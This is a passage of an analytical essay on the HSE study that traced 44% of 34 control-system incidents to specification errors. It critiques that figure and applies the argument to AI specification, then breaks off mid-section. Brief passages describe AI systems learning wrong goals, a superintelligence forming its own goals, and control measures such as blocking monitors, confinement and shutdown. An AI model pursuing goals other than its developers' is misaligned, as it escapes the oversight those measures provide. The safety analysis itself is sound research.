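# The HSE study "Out of Control" (HSG238) and specification error in AI

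## What the HSE study did and what it found

*Out of Control* is a booklet in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. A control system is the sensors, switches, wiring and logic that run a machine or a plant. HSE traced the main mistake in each incident to a stage of the work. The most common stage was specification, which accounted for 44% of the incidents, a figure safety engineers still quote. A specification states what a system must do and how dependably it must do it, and must be written before design begins.

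The booklet first appeared in 1995. The second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), has the series number HSG238. HSE overhauled the references and made small changes to the guidance where legislation and standards had changed. It left the incident analysis alone because it judged that the findings and detailed lessons still held. HSE adapted the text for the web in January 2010, and the booklet is now free to download. The numbers in all these versions therefore describe incidents from before 1995.

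HSE wrote "Out of Control" to teach the people who use, design, manufacture and install control systems about the technical causes of failure. It used real cases whose defects it considered obvious and preventable.

### One machine and its specification

In a bakery dough mixer with a hinged lid over the blades, for example, the bowl, blades and motor are the equipment under control. The control system consists of the start button, a switch that detects whether the lid is shut, some logic, and a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch that feeds power to the motor. The lid switch and contactor together form an interlock. HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance document for major chemical sites, distinguishes an interlock, a device that blocks an action that might start a hazard, from a trip, which detects that the plant has passed a safe limit and returns it to a safe state.

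The specification for this interlock consists of a functional requirement and a safety integrity requirement. The functional requirement might be that the motor must not run while the lid is open and the blades must stop before a hand can reach them. The safety integrity requirement limits how often the interlock may fail, for example to no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. HSE defines safety integrity as the probability that a system will perform its safety function satisfactorily when needed, under all stated conditions and within a stated period. Engineers express the limit as a probability of failure on demand if the function is needed no more than once a year, and as a failure rate per hour if it is in frequent or constant use, like the interlock on the mixer's lid.

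A machine can easily meet its functional requirement without meeting its integrity requirement. A mixer with a cheap lid switch stops correctly during the acceptance test and may keep doing so for months, but nobody could tell from watching it whether it meets its integrity requirement.

The mixer goes through a series of stages that engineers call its safety lifecycle: hazard analysis (who can reach the blades, and when?), specification, design, installation, commissioning, operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. John Brazendale, an HSE engineer, explained why these stages matter in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), a conference paper published in the same year as the booklet's first edition. The paper separates random hardware faults, which arise from wear and occur at unpredictable times, from systematic faults, which are mistakes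 that people build into a system. A worn lid switch is a random fault, and a second switch or a regular test will usually deal with it. If the hazard analysis missed that cleaners run the mixer with the lid up, that is a systematic fault. Every copy of the machine has it from the first day, and a test against the specification will not reveal it, because the specification contains the same mistake.

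The booklet follows the lifecycle of IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, which in 1995 was still a draft numbered IEC 1508. The standard grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels. A rarely needed function may fail on up to one demand in ten at level 1, and on fewer than one in ten thousand at level 4. HSE's specialists contributed strongly to writing the standard, according to Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

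### How HSE sorted the incidents

People had reported the 34 incidents to HSE or pointed them out to it. The booklet describes 12 in detail and summarises the other 22. For the detailed incidents, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists fatal crushing, amputation, trapping, a microwave injury, gas releases, an acid spillage, a drilling rig that tilted and a radiation shield that malfunctioned.

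HSE gave each incident exactly one primary cause and, where it saw fit, contributory causes as well. The causes on offer were stages of the lifecycle. Hodgins (2024), in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, sets out the scheme:

- specification, divided into functional requirements and safety integrity requirements
- design and implementation
- installation and commissioning
- operation and maintenance, divided into the actions of operating staff and the work of maintenance staff
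- changes after commissioning, divided into modification and decommissioning

So HSE classified each incident by the stage at which the decisive mistake was made, regardless of which component eventually went wrong. Brazendale reprinted the booklet's account of one example, a gas release at a chemicals plant.

A valve on a reactor opened without a command, the waste gas vent line ruptured, and noxious gas escaped. Investigators found the valve in working order and found no manual or programmed command to open it, so they turned to the electronics between the computer and the valve. The computer sent messages to several output cards along shared wires, and each card was supposed to respond only to its own address. The card that drove the gas valve had two alternative inputs for one of the address lines, bit 15, and the installer had to connect the unused input to electrical ground. Nobody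 had done this, so the card's address was not unique and it acted on messages meant for a different card.

The same omission affected a second gas valve. The omission had gone unnoticed since commissioning six years earlier, until a particular combination of plant states revealed it. HSE classified the incident under installation and commissioning. It listed two contributory factors: a pre-delivery inspection that overlooked the missing connection, and a "questionable decision" to let a safety-related system depend on the status of a single bit. That was a design decision, and another analyst might have classified it as the primary cause.

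### A freeze, an interlock and a shield door

HSE's example of an inadequate functional requirement is a computer-controlled plant that "froze" when a fault occurred. A closely similar account appeared more than a decade earlier in a safety newsletter of the chemical company ICI (Kletz, 1981, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*). Almost nothing broke in the incident the newsletter describes. The two accounts may describe the same incident, but this is unconfirmed.

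The plant was a batch reactor at another company. Its programmers had set the computer to respond to any fault by leaving every controlled variable as it was and sounding an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the reflux condenser, which removes the heat of the reaction. The computer therefore kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the open air.

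Meanwhile, the operators had understandably gone to investigate the signal that the gearbox was short of oil. By the time they found that the signal was false, it was too late.

The only hardware fault was one false signal, and the program ran exactly as written. A more reliable computer, or two computers in parallel, would have held the water at the same low flow. The plant lacked a correct specification of what the control system had to do if a fault appeared just after the catalyst was added. The team had done a hazard study of the plant, but its members did not understand how the computer worked and, in Kletz's phrase, treated it as a "black box". Kletz objects to blanket instructions such as "when a fault develops, do this", because the right action during start-up may be the wrong one later in the batch. Engineers therefore have to consider each fault separately in each operating mode.

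The rule also left the operators to deal with the problem. HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and in this case the alarm led them to check the gearbox.

In one case, the error was in the safety integrity half of the specification. An interlock relied on an inadequate contactor and a single channel, which is one complete path from the sensor through the logic to the switch that cuts the power. With only one channel, any single dangerous fault along the path removes the protection. In the mixer, for example, a contactor that can't handle its load can stick closed, and the motor can then keep running even though the lid switch works. The functional requirement, no power with the lid open, would be correct, but the specification would lack a figure for how reliably the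 power must go off.

Such a figure directly affects the hardware. Under the 1995 draft of the standard, as Brazendale reproduced it, a protection system at integrity level 3 had to keep working with one fault present, even if its parts had well-known failure modes, unless those parts had thorough automatic self-checking. A designer following that rule could not have used a plain single-channel interlock. The case counts as a specification failure because, under HSE's scheme, it matters whether anyone had given the designer an integrity level to meet. Many engineers would instead call a poor choice of contactor a design error.

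The shield-door incident happened much later in a system's life. A shield door, which separates people from a source of radiation, malfunctioned after three changes to the installation, none of them properly controlled. HSE classed it as a modification failure. Such changes are dangerous in combination because the person making the third usually works from the original drawings or from memory and does not know about the other two. A change that would have been harmless to the system as commissioned may then remove the last remaining protection. Even a flawless original specification does not prevent this, because it no longer describes the system.

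### The results

Brazendale published the percentages to one decimal place. With 34 incidents, only one set of whole numbers fits them.

| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Exact share | Share as usually quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% | 15% |
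| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% | 6% |
| Total | 34 | 100% | 100% |

(The 20% ought to be 21%. Rounding it down makes the column add up to 100.)

Of the 15 specification incidents, 4 (12% of all incidents) appear to have had inadequate functional requirements and 11 (32%) inadequate safety integrity requirements. This split is less well attested than the five main figures, since Brazendale's chart has only a single slice for specification. If the split is right, the typical case would be like the interlock, where people asked for the right thing but did not settle how dependable it had to be. Such cases would outnumber those like the frozen reactor, where people told a machine to do the wrong thing, by nearly three to one, even though the phrase "inadequate specification" suggests the second kind.

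A trade report on the second edition of HSE's study ran under the headline *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, and FMLink likewise reported that about three-fifths of failures are built in before operation starts. Hodgins shows that this figure comes from adding the specification incidents to the design and implementation incidents, which gives 20 out of 34, or 59%. But installation and commissioning also come before operation. Including the two incidents from that stage brings the total to 22, or 65%. One of the two involved the gas valve with the missing ground connection, a fault that was present for six years before the incident.

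Brazendale gives two reasons why the specifications were inadequate. On some projects the engineers had not analysed the hazards of the equipment under control thoroughly enough. On others they had not worked out what a critical failure of the control system itself would mean for the specification. He attributes many of these lapses to weak safety management, but warns that 34 incidents are too few for statistical significance.

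In 2002, Bowell and colleagues described HSE's plans for a successor to the booklet, with more incidents and a classification matched to IEC 61508. The research went ahead and led to a three-part HSE report, *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems*, which reviews existing methods of causal analysis, recommends a new scheme and gives guidance on using it. The 2003 edition of the booklet still used the original 34 incidents.

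### The remedies

HSE's general remedy is to work systematically through every stage of the lifecycle, because testing at the end comes too late for most of these mistakes. Brazendale argues that nobody can fully test a computer-based system, since some set of inputs the designer never tried will always turn up in service. The effort therefore has to go into preventing errors, which is a job for managers as much as for engineers. Managers need to plan the safety work, give it to competent people, review it, and keep users, suppliers and contractors in touch with one another.

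Most of the advice concerns the start of a project. Engineers should analyse the hazards of the equipment under control before they specify its controls, and return to the analysis as the design becomes more detailed. They should include the control system's own failures among the hazards. The specification should then define the safe state of the plant and the conditions that call for a safety action, and it should cover start-up and maintenance as well as normal running. Each safety function needs its own target integrity level. The reactor in Kletz's newsletter illustrates the questions engineers need to ask, such as exactly what the computer will do if the flow is too high, too low or reversed, or if power or a signal is lost, and what will then happen to the plant. If the result would be dangerous, Kletz advises considering different instructions for the computer and an independent back-up.

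HSE drew its advice on installation and commissioning from the gas release. It recommended that companies write the procedures as explicitly as they can and require the technician's signature once thorough inspections and functional tests are complete. It also recommended that technical managers monitor those records and take part in the work.

Changes after commissioning, the second-largest group, need their own procedure. HSE asks companies to prevent unauthorised modifications, make sure that authorised ones are not ill conceived, have competent people design and implement them, and verify afterwards that the change has not impaired the safety function or its integrity. In the draft standard's lifecycle diagram, an arrow leads from modification back to whichever earlier stage the change affects, so the shield door would have gone back to an earlier stage three times.

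## How far the numbers support the claim that specification dominates

HSE warned that the sample in "Out of Control" was small and that its results had low statistical significance. It also suggested that most control-system failures "may have their root cause" in an inadequate specification. Even with the "may", that claim goes further than the data. Specification was the largest of the five groups of primary causes, but it accounted for 15 of the 34 incidents, less than half.

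Chance alone could have moved the figure a long way. If the 34 incidents were a random sample of all control-system incidents, the true share of specification failures could plausibly be anything from 29% to a little over 60% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion in a small sample).

The ranking is shaky too. Changes after commissioning came second, with 7 incidents to specification's 15. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time (a two-sided exact test), which is above the usual 5% threshold. For specification's lead over design and implementation, 15 to 5, the figure is about 4%, which is below the threshold.

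The share with inadequate functional requirements is just as uncertain. It rests on 4 incidents, and its interval runs from about 5% to 27%.

### Who chose the incidents, and who sorted them

These calculations treat the incidents as a random sample, but HSE used cases that had come to its attention and were useful for teaching. Random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out after twenty years, may well be under-represented because they teach little. The classification scheme also had no separate category for them.

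HSE also had no comparison group of machines that ran without trouble. IEC 61508 was still a draft, so many specifications of the time presumably lacked a safety integrity level, including those for machines that never hurt anyone. If so, its absence in 11 incidents is weak evidence that the absence caused them.

The counts also depend on the judgement of whoever classified the incidents. Suppose a second analyst classified 5 of those 11 safety-integrity incidents as design errors. The interlock with the inadequate contactor would be an obvious candidate. Specification would fall from 15 to 10 and design would rise from 5 to 10, tying them at 10 each. Another analyst could decide that the 5 original design incidents happened because nobody had told the designers what was needed. Specification would then account for 20 of the 34 incidents, or 59%.

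Experts disagree in this way even about famous accidents. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its navigation software tried to convert a number too large for the format that had to hold it. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, called this a requirements error because the programmers had worked to the requirements of Ariane 4, and nobody had carried the permitted range of the number over to Ariane 5. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, classified the same accident as poor programming in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*.

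The textbook boundary between requirements (what a system does) and design (how it does it) is hard to draw. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer used the example of a package-sorting system to argue that "how" decisions unavoidably change the "what". Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, think this is true of software in general. If so, some incidents cannot be correctly assigned to one or the other, and a scheme that allows only one primary cause will hide this.

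### Errors that engineers found in testing

The best-known supporting evidence comes from Lutz's (1993) *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which examined 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the error likely.

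About half the faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. Others were missing operations, such as a check that incoming data made sense, or limits set to the wrong value. The main human error behind all of these was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of such cases the requirement was missing. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams.

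Unlike HSE, Lutz had a comparison group, because she also looked at errors with no bearing on safety. Those errors more often came from the design phase. This is decent evidence that requirements matter especially for safety, at least on two projects of the same kind.

Lutz's category of requirements errors is wider than HSE's category of specification errors. If a programmer misreads a correct requirement, Lutz counts a requirements error, while HSE would presumably have put the mistake under design and implementation. Testers found all the errors in Lutz's analysis during integration and system testing, so none had caused an accident. The errors that testers catch may be a different mix from the ones they miss. Since tests against a specification tend to miss mistakes in the specification, counts of test defects may understate the share of specification errors.

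Lutz and Mikulski later looked, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, for anomalies in which engineers discovered a new requirement or found that they had misunderstood an old one. They counted 65 among 326 test reports from the twin Mars Exploration Rovers (20%), and 25 among 189 highly critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight (13%). They each classified every report separately, then settled their differences. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the test reports covered every level of severity and came from a different project.

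Many of these 90 cases were not defects in a specification. In 34 of them, the software behaved correctly but surprised the people using it. Of the 11 flight anomalies that led to a new software requirement, 4 involved hardware that had failed or degraded. One spacecraft's damaged solar array could not deploy correctly, so engineers added a software function to deal with it. The other 7 involved unusual events, such as an outflow of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. The original specification may have been reasonable in such cases, even though the fix was a new requirement.

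Counts of ordinary bug reports give lower figures, which vary widely. *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, a critical paper of about 2006 by Johnson and Holloway of the University of Glasgow and NASA's Langley Research Center, cites two of these counts. In one, Otto Vinter classified more than 1,000 bug reports from seven embedded real-time projects and attributed 24% to requirements, slightly less than the 25% he attributed to "functionality", his largest category. Of the requirements bugs, 48% were misunderstandings, 27% involved requirements that had changed, and 19% were missing constraints. Missing constraints, the type closest to HSE's frozen reactor, therefore made up less than 5% of all the reports.

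Vinter had built on earlier work by Boris Beizer, who went through more than 16,000 bug reports from projects funded by the US government and attributed only 8% to requirements. Johnson and Holloway doubt that government projects were three times better at requirements. They attribute the difference to the number of categories. Beizer used several dozen and Vinter used nine, so each of Vinter's categories would take in a larger share of the bugs.

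NASA (2013) described a review of spacecraft software problems in which the reviewers traced most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface", as opposed to coding errors. This is good evidence against blaming coding errors for most of the problems, but the reviewers grouped requirements with design, so their results give no figure for specification alone.

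### Causes of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the founders of software safety as a field, made bolder claims about accidents. In 1986 she wrote that most accidents involving software come from errors in the requirements specification, and she later said that nearly all the serious ones trace to flaws in the requirements. Part of her point is conceptual, because engineers who measure software reliability usually define a failure as a departure from the specification. By that definition, a program that faithfully carries out a dangerous specification never fails, even if it hurts people.

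How often this happens is an empirical question, and some of the figures in circulation are poorly sourced. In his 1998 analysis of Ariane 5, Ladkin wrote that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Lutz worked. Ladkin may have meant her study, but it counted errors found in testing, so it could not support a figure for failures in service.

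Prokop's list allows a partial check. She and her colleagues at NASA collected 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace, in which software did something unexpected and caused harm, loss or a close call. For each one they asked whether some extra code could have prevented it. The answer was yes for 22, or 40%. They put only 10, or 18%, down to programming mistakes of the traditional kind. (The paper's abstract gives 16%, but the table of incidents supports 18%.)

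This fits the weaker half of Leveson's claim, that coding slips are a minor cause. It is much less clear that the 40% are all requirements failures, and Prokop herself doubts it. In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line and their navigation and communication computers crashed. Someone could have written a requirement that the software must cope with the date line, but Prokop asks whether engineers would have been more likely to find the problem by testing the aircraft as pilots would fly it. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors.

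| What the analysts counted | Number | Share linked to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Control-system incidents (HSE) | 34 | 44% |
| Mostly aerospace software incidents | 55 | 40% at most, as "missing code" |
| Bug reports, seven embedded projects | over 1,000 | 24% |
| Test anomalies, Mars rovers | 326 | 20% |
| Critical flight anomalies, seven spacecraft | 189 | 13% |
| Bug reports, US government projects | over 16,000 | 8% |

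The two collections of real incidents have the highest shares of specification errors. This pattern would arise if mistakes in requirements slip through testing more easily than other mistakes, but also if accident investigators, knowing the outcome, are quicker to find a requirement that somebody should have written.

### The case that analysts blame requirements too readily

Johnson and Holloway argue for the second explanation. They describe a form of hindsight bias in which people reason, roughly, that the engineers would have fixed the problem had they known about it, so there must have been a failure to capture the requirement. This reasoning works for any accident, so it can't distinguish one cause from another. They add that many researchers have an interest in promoting particular techniques, and that showing a technique can detect a type of fault is much easier than showing it would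 have prevented a given accident.

Their example is a Boeing 717 that lost its right engine a few minutes after take-off in Australia in October 2002. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had shut down, and the controller then cut power to the fuel valve, which sprang closed. The developers had filled unused memory in channel A with binary ones. Some of these had flipped to zeros, which made the channel's self-checks fail. An investigator could easily call this a requirements error, a wrong assumption about the conditions in which the software had to work.

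Channel B had a different problem. Repeated heating and cooling had cracked the solder joints at five resistors, and channel A used the same type of resistor. About three weeks later the left engine of the same aircraft lost power too, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels. A better rule for filling the memory would not have prevented the cracks. The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, changed how the resistors were attached, and corrected software that had failed to pass on warnings of intermittent faults. None of the recommendations after the incident dealt directly with how engineers write requirements.

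One aircraft can't show how often analysts make this mistake, and Johnson and Holloway accept that requirements played a part even here. Their argument also depends on investigators looking in the right places, and investigators often don't. In a review of spacecraft accidents, Leveson noted that several official reports implicated the software, but the investigations hadn't examined how it was developed. Such gaps could lead people to miss failures in requirements as easily as to assume them.

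Ladkin and Sieker give the best reply, which applies to safety requirements in particular. They accept that requirements and design usually intermingle, but argue that a safety requirement comes first because it follows from an analysis of how the physical equipment can hurt someone. For example, "The blades must not turn while the lid is open" mentions no variable, memory address or line of code, and it applies however the controls are built. An investigator can therefore check the project's files to see whether the hazard analysis listed the danger before design began. That is a much stricter test than asking whether somebody could have written a better requirement.

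Ladkin and Sieker assume that the hazard analysis is complete, but they concede that engineers can check completeness only against criteria of their own choosing. They also confine their argument to functional requirements, so it covers only 4 of HSE's 15 specification incidents and leaves out the 11 that an analyst could most easily recode.

They also cite evidence free of hindsight, since no accident had happened. Steven Miller and colleagues translated the written requirements for part of an aircraft's flight guidance system into formal logic and checked them against a model of the intended behaviour. The requirements were supposed to be complete, unambiguous and consistent, but the team modified virtually all of them. At a chemical plant, the computer scientist David Harel found three conflicting statements, in three different places, of when the system should alert the operator to a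 high temperature. Defective specifications are evidently common, but these examples don't show how many accidents they cause.

One practical argument for attending to specifications doesn't depend on the 44% figure. Ladkin and Sieker report a rule of thumb that an error costs 5 to 10 times as much to fix for each stage it survives. A requirements error that lasts through design and coding into testing would then cost at least 125 times as much to fix as one caught at the start. They treat this as a rough guide, since the result depends on how many stages one counts. But if it is even approximately right, early checking could be worth the money even if the true share were 20%.

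### How the finding changed in the retelling

Most people who cite the study leave out HSE's caution. Trevor Kletz, who wrote up the overheated reactor for ICI, called inadequate specification the "main cause", which readers can easily take to mean more than half. The trade report *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'* limits its figure to "these incidents" in the text, but its headline applies the figure to control-system accidents in general. FMLink extended it to "all control system failures". With only 34 incidents, the confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 42% to 74%.

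By 2024, some versions of the claim no longer included the figure. According to IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024), the booklet highlighted that "most failures" stemmed from decisions made before the plant was built. The conference presentation *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* (2006) expresses the same idea without reference to HSE, listing poor requirements as a root cause of "many (or most)" accidents involving software-intensive systems.

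Hodgins's article repeats the 44% figure but changes its meaning by describing it as "incorrect equipment specified for the application". To an instrument engineer, specifying a valve means choosing one from a catalogue, and HSE could well have put a wrong choice under design. A plant manager who read only this version might spend more on equipment selection and never look at the hazard analysis, where HSE wanted the effort to start.

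Johnson and Holloway's own paper has the oddest version. They credit "Out of Control" with a review of software failures in which requirements accounted for 40%, hardware for 26%, "system use" for about 17%, software bugs for 11% and maintenance for 6%. HSE's scheme had no headings for hardware or software bugs, and the study covered more than software. The origin of these figures is unclear. The 40% can't be an exact count from the booklet's 34 incidents, because 13 would be 38% and 14 would be 41%.

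## How the argument is applied to AI

Searches for "Out of Control" by title and by its series number, HSG238, turn up no AI safety text that cites the booklet, although such searches can easily miss a footnote. People who make a similar argument about AI mostly start from Leveson's claims about software accidents, or from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and recording what a system has to do. Few of them would put it as bluntly as this:

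1. Engineered systems fail mostly because people specify the wrong thing.
2. The objectives of AI systems are harder to specify than those of ordinary machines.
3. So AI systems will fail mostly because people specify the wrong thing.

Premise 1 is too strong. HSE attributed 44% of the incidents it studied to specification errors, and the share was much lower in most counts of bugs and test anomalies. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that specification errors are common and worth looking for early. Premise 2 has better support.

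Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the share of failures due to specification also depends on how many failures have other causes. Suppose AI doubled the specification failures in HSE's sample, from 15 to 30, and tripled all the others, from 19 to 57. The share due to specification would fall from 44% to 34%.

Machine learning adds a training stage that HSE's lifecycle did not have, which is a reason to expect new failures of other kinds. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even if its developers specified the right one, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. They treat this and misspecified goals as the two general ways training by reward can go wrong, but don't estimate how often each happens.

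### What counts as a specification in machine learning

An engineer can turn a one-sentence requirement for a dough mixer's interlock into logic. The developers of a learned system supply examples or rewards instead of writing its rules, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. Their specification is therefore spread over several places.

The most obvious source of specification error in AI is the loss or reward function, the formula for the score that training minimises or maximises. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of patients' healthcare as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, far less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The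 developers had worried about bias but missed the risk of using cost to measure illness.

Training data is a less obvious form of specification. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, compare it with the low-level requirements of conventional safety software. Engineers normally break down a high-level requirement, sometimes into formulas or pseudo-code, until a programmer can write the code without guessing. In a learned system, nobody writes these low-level requirements, and the training data takes their place.

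Banks and Ashmore use the fictional example of an unmanned aircraft that has to detect whether it has landed on an unprepared strip. The high-level requirement lists four states (in the air, on approach, landing and landed) and the sensor readings that a neural network must use to tell them apart. Data from recorded and simulated landings supplies the rest of the specification. A very smooth landing in wet conditions may produce readings much like those of normal flight but be labelled "landing". This is equivalent to a contradiction in a written specification, and the engineers may have to add a sensor to resolve it. Banks and Ashmore list nine properties that engineers need to establish, including that the data is sufficient, unbiased and consistent, and that it covers faulty sensors as well as normal flight. They don't claim that the list is complete.

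On this view, the people who label the data are writing part of the specification, and the same person may label the same item differently on different occasions. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81% of their second labels matched the first.

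Developers of language models also write documents that describe how a model should behave. Finally, there are limits on deployment, which car engineers call the operational design domain. These cover conditions such as road type, weather and time of day. A missing limit can be as dangerous as a wrong objective. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a Tesla that drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016 while Autopilot was on, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let drivers disengage for long periods. Dobbe proposes making the vision system detect such trucks or restricting it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

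The size of the specification problem in AI depends on which of these things one counts. Banks and Ashmore would call a training set with too few pictures of pedestrians at night a specification error, while many engineers would call it an implementation fault. HSE's analysts had the same difficulty classifying the inadequate contactor.

When writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, discuss specification error, they usually mean only a wrong objective. Bengio and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got what he asked for. The closest match in HSE's scheme is an inadequate functional requirement, which accounted for 12% of the incidents. Another 32% concerned how dependably a safety function had to work, which brings the proportion attributed to specification to 44%. Anyone who cites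 the 44% to support a concern about wrong objectives is therefore relying mostly on incidents that involved a different problem.

### Leveson's lessons and requirements engineering

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that highly reliable software isn't necessarily safe, which Dobbe supports with Leveson's claim about flawed requirements in software accidents. Dobbe considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the clearest case of this problem. They are complex and flexible, and developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them, which in Dobbe's view makes them "unsafe by design". The argument relies on Leveson's experience with conventional software. Dobbe gives several examples of harm from AI but doesn't count their causes.

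Another of the seven lessons is hard to reconcile with any such count. Leveson objects to tracing accidents back through a chain of events to a root cause, because investigators who do this tend to single out technical faults and operator errors and overlook the organisation around them. The blog post *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, likewise tells AI safety researchers that no disaster has a single root cause. HSE could calculate its percentages only because it assigned each incident one primary cause. People who accept Leveson's objection can still use her work to argue for better hazard analysis, but they can't consistently claim that specification is the main cause of most failures.

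Kroll and colleagues argue that many developers have abandoned requirements engineering because they believe machine learning is an entirely new kind of software engineering. They want developers to be able to trace a system's behaviour back to recorded decisions. But they also stress that the way components interact can cause an accident even when every component meets its specification. A defender of the specification argument could reply that somebody should have written a requirement for the whole system that ruled out the interaction, but this is the hindsight reasoning that Johnson and Holloway complained about.

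Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, considered a more speculative case, an AI far more capable than people. They believed they were the first to describe its safety as a requirements problem. Formal logic could remove the ambiguity from a request for paperclips, but someone would still have to link the symbol for "paperclip" to real paperclips, which would leave room for misunderstanding. Requirements could also be missing, and they saw no general solution to that problem.

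They identify a gap in the theory as well. Requirements engineers have a formula for their task. Given assumptions about the world (K), goals (G), quality constraints (Q) and preferences (A), they have to find plans (P) such that:

K, P |~ G, Q, A

The symbol |~ means that the left side normally yields the right side, although new information can overturn the conclusion. G contains the goals of the people who want the system. A superintelligence would probably form its own goals and could change them while running, but the formula has no term for these. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a new formula that covers both sets of goals and their alignment, but they don't supply one. They are more hopeful about outside controls, such as confining the system or shutting it down if a test detects dangerous activity. They think engineers could write these as ordinary constraints.

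They also doubt that earlier safety research can help much, because it concentrates on hazards in a system's environment and on functions that fail. That seems too pessimistic. Safety engineers have for decades studied cases like Kletz's overheated reactor, in which the program did exactly what it was programmed to do. Car engineers now have a separate standard for functions that can be dangerous even when they work as designed.

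### Complete and partial specifications

According to a paper from ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. Together with their opaque decision-making, this makes hazard analysis very difficult. Banks and Ashmore remark that machine learning is arguably the wrong tool for a safety-related job if engineers can state the exact behaviour they want. People therefore tend to use it where they can't write a full specification, which partly explains why specifications are missing.

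Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof specification isn't feasible in general, because it could require developers to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. For example, if 30 yes-or-no facts about a situation determine whether an action is acceptable, there are more than a billion combinations to consider. Bengio and colleagues compare this with law, where companies find ways to act immorally but legally despite centuries of drafting.

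The argument doesn't apply to every requirement. "The blades must not turn while the lid is open" covers an unlimited number of situations in one line, because the danger has a simple physical description. Harms such as fraud, manipulation and bad medical advice are difficult to specify because nobody has a description of them that is both short and exact. Premise 2 is about the breadth of the task, so an AI system that controls a valve may be no harder to specify than an ordinary controller, while one that runs a business is much harder.

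Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers have to accept less than a complete guarantee, as aviation does. Aviation regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can yet quantify the risks of AI so precisely. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate AI system that would estimate the probability that an action violates the safety specification. If the probability were above a threshold on any plausible reading of the specification, the system would block the action. This would make ambiguity less dangerous, though someone would still have to set the threshold, and the estimates would have to be accurate.

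For components such as a car's pedestrian detector, Shahbeigi and Hawkins likewise find a full specification impractical but consider a partial one viable. Engineers can set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the training data, define the operating conditions, and monitor the component in service. They can also specify the component's behaviour by comparison with a person's. One group of researchers proposed that the detector should still recognise an object after a change to the image if a human driver can. This avoids having to define "pedestrian", but it sets the standard no higher than human eyesight. Shahbeigi and Hawkins leave open how much partial specification is enough.

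### The dispute between Achiam and Byrnes

In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough to make AI safe. He said that people worried about human extinction had rejected these practices wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in the field was willing to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He had in mind a document of hundreds of pages, with specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. It would cover both halves of a specification in HSE's sense, since error tolerances belong to safety integrity.

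Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes had spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a solar probe, though he doesn't call himself an expert in that kind of work. His colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a quantity at a set interval of milliseconds within a stated noise limit. They had models that predicted the part would work, and they tested those predictions against detailed measurements.

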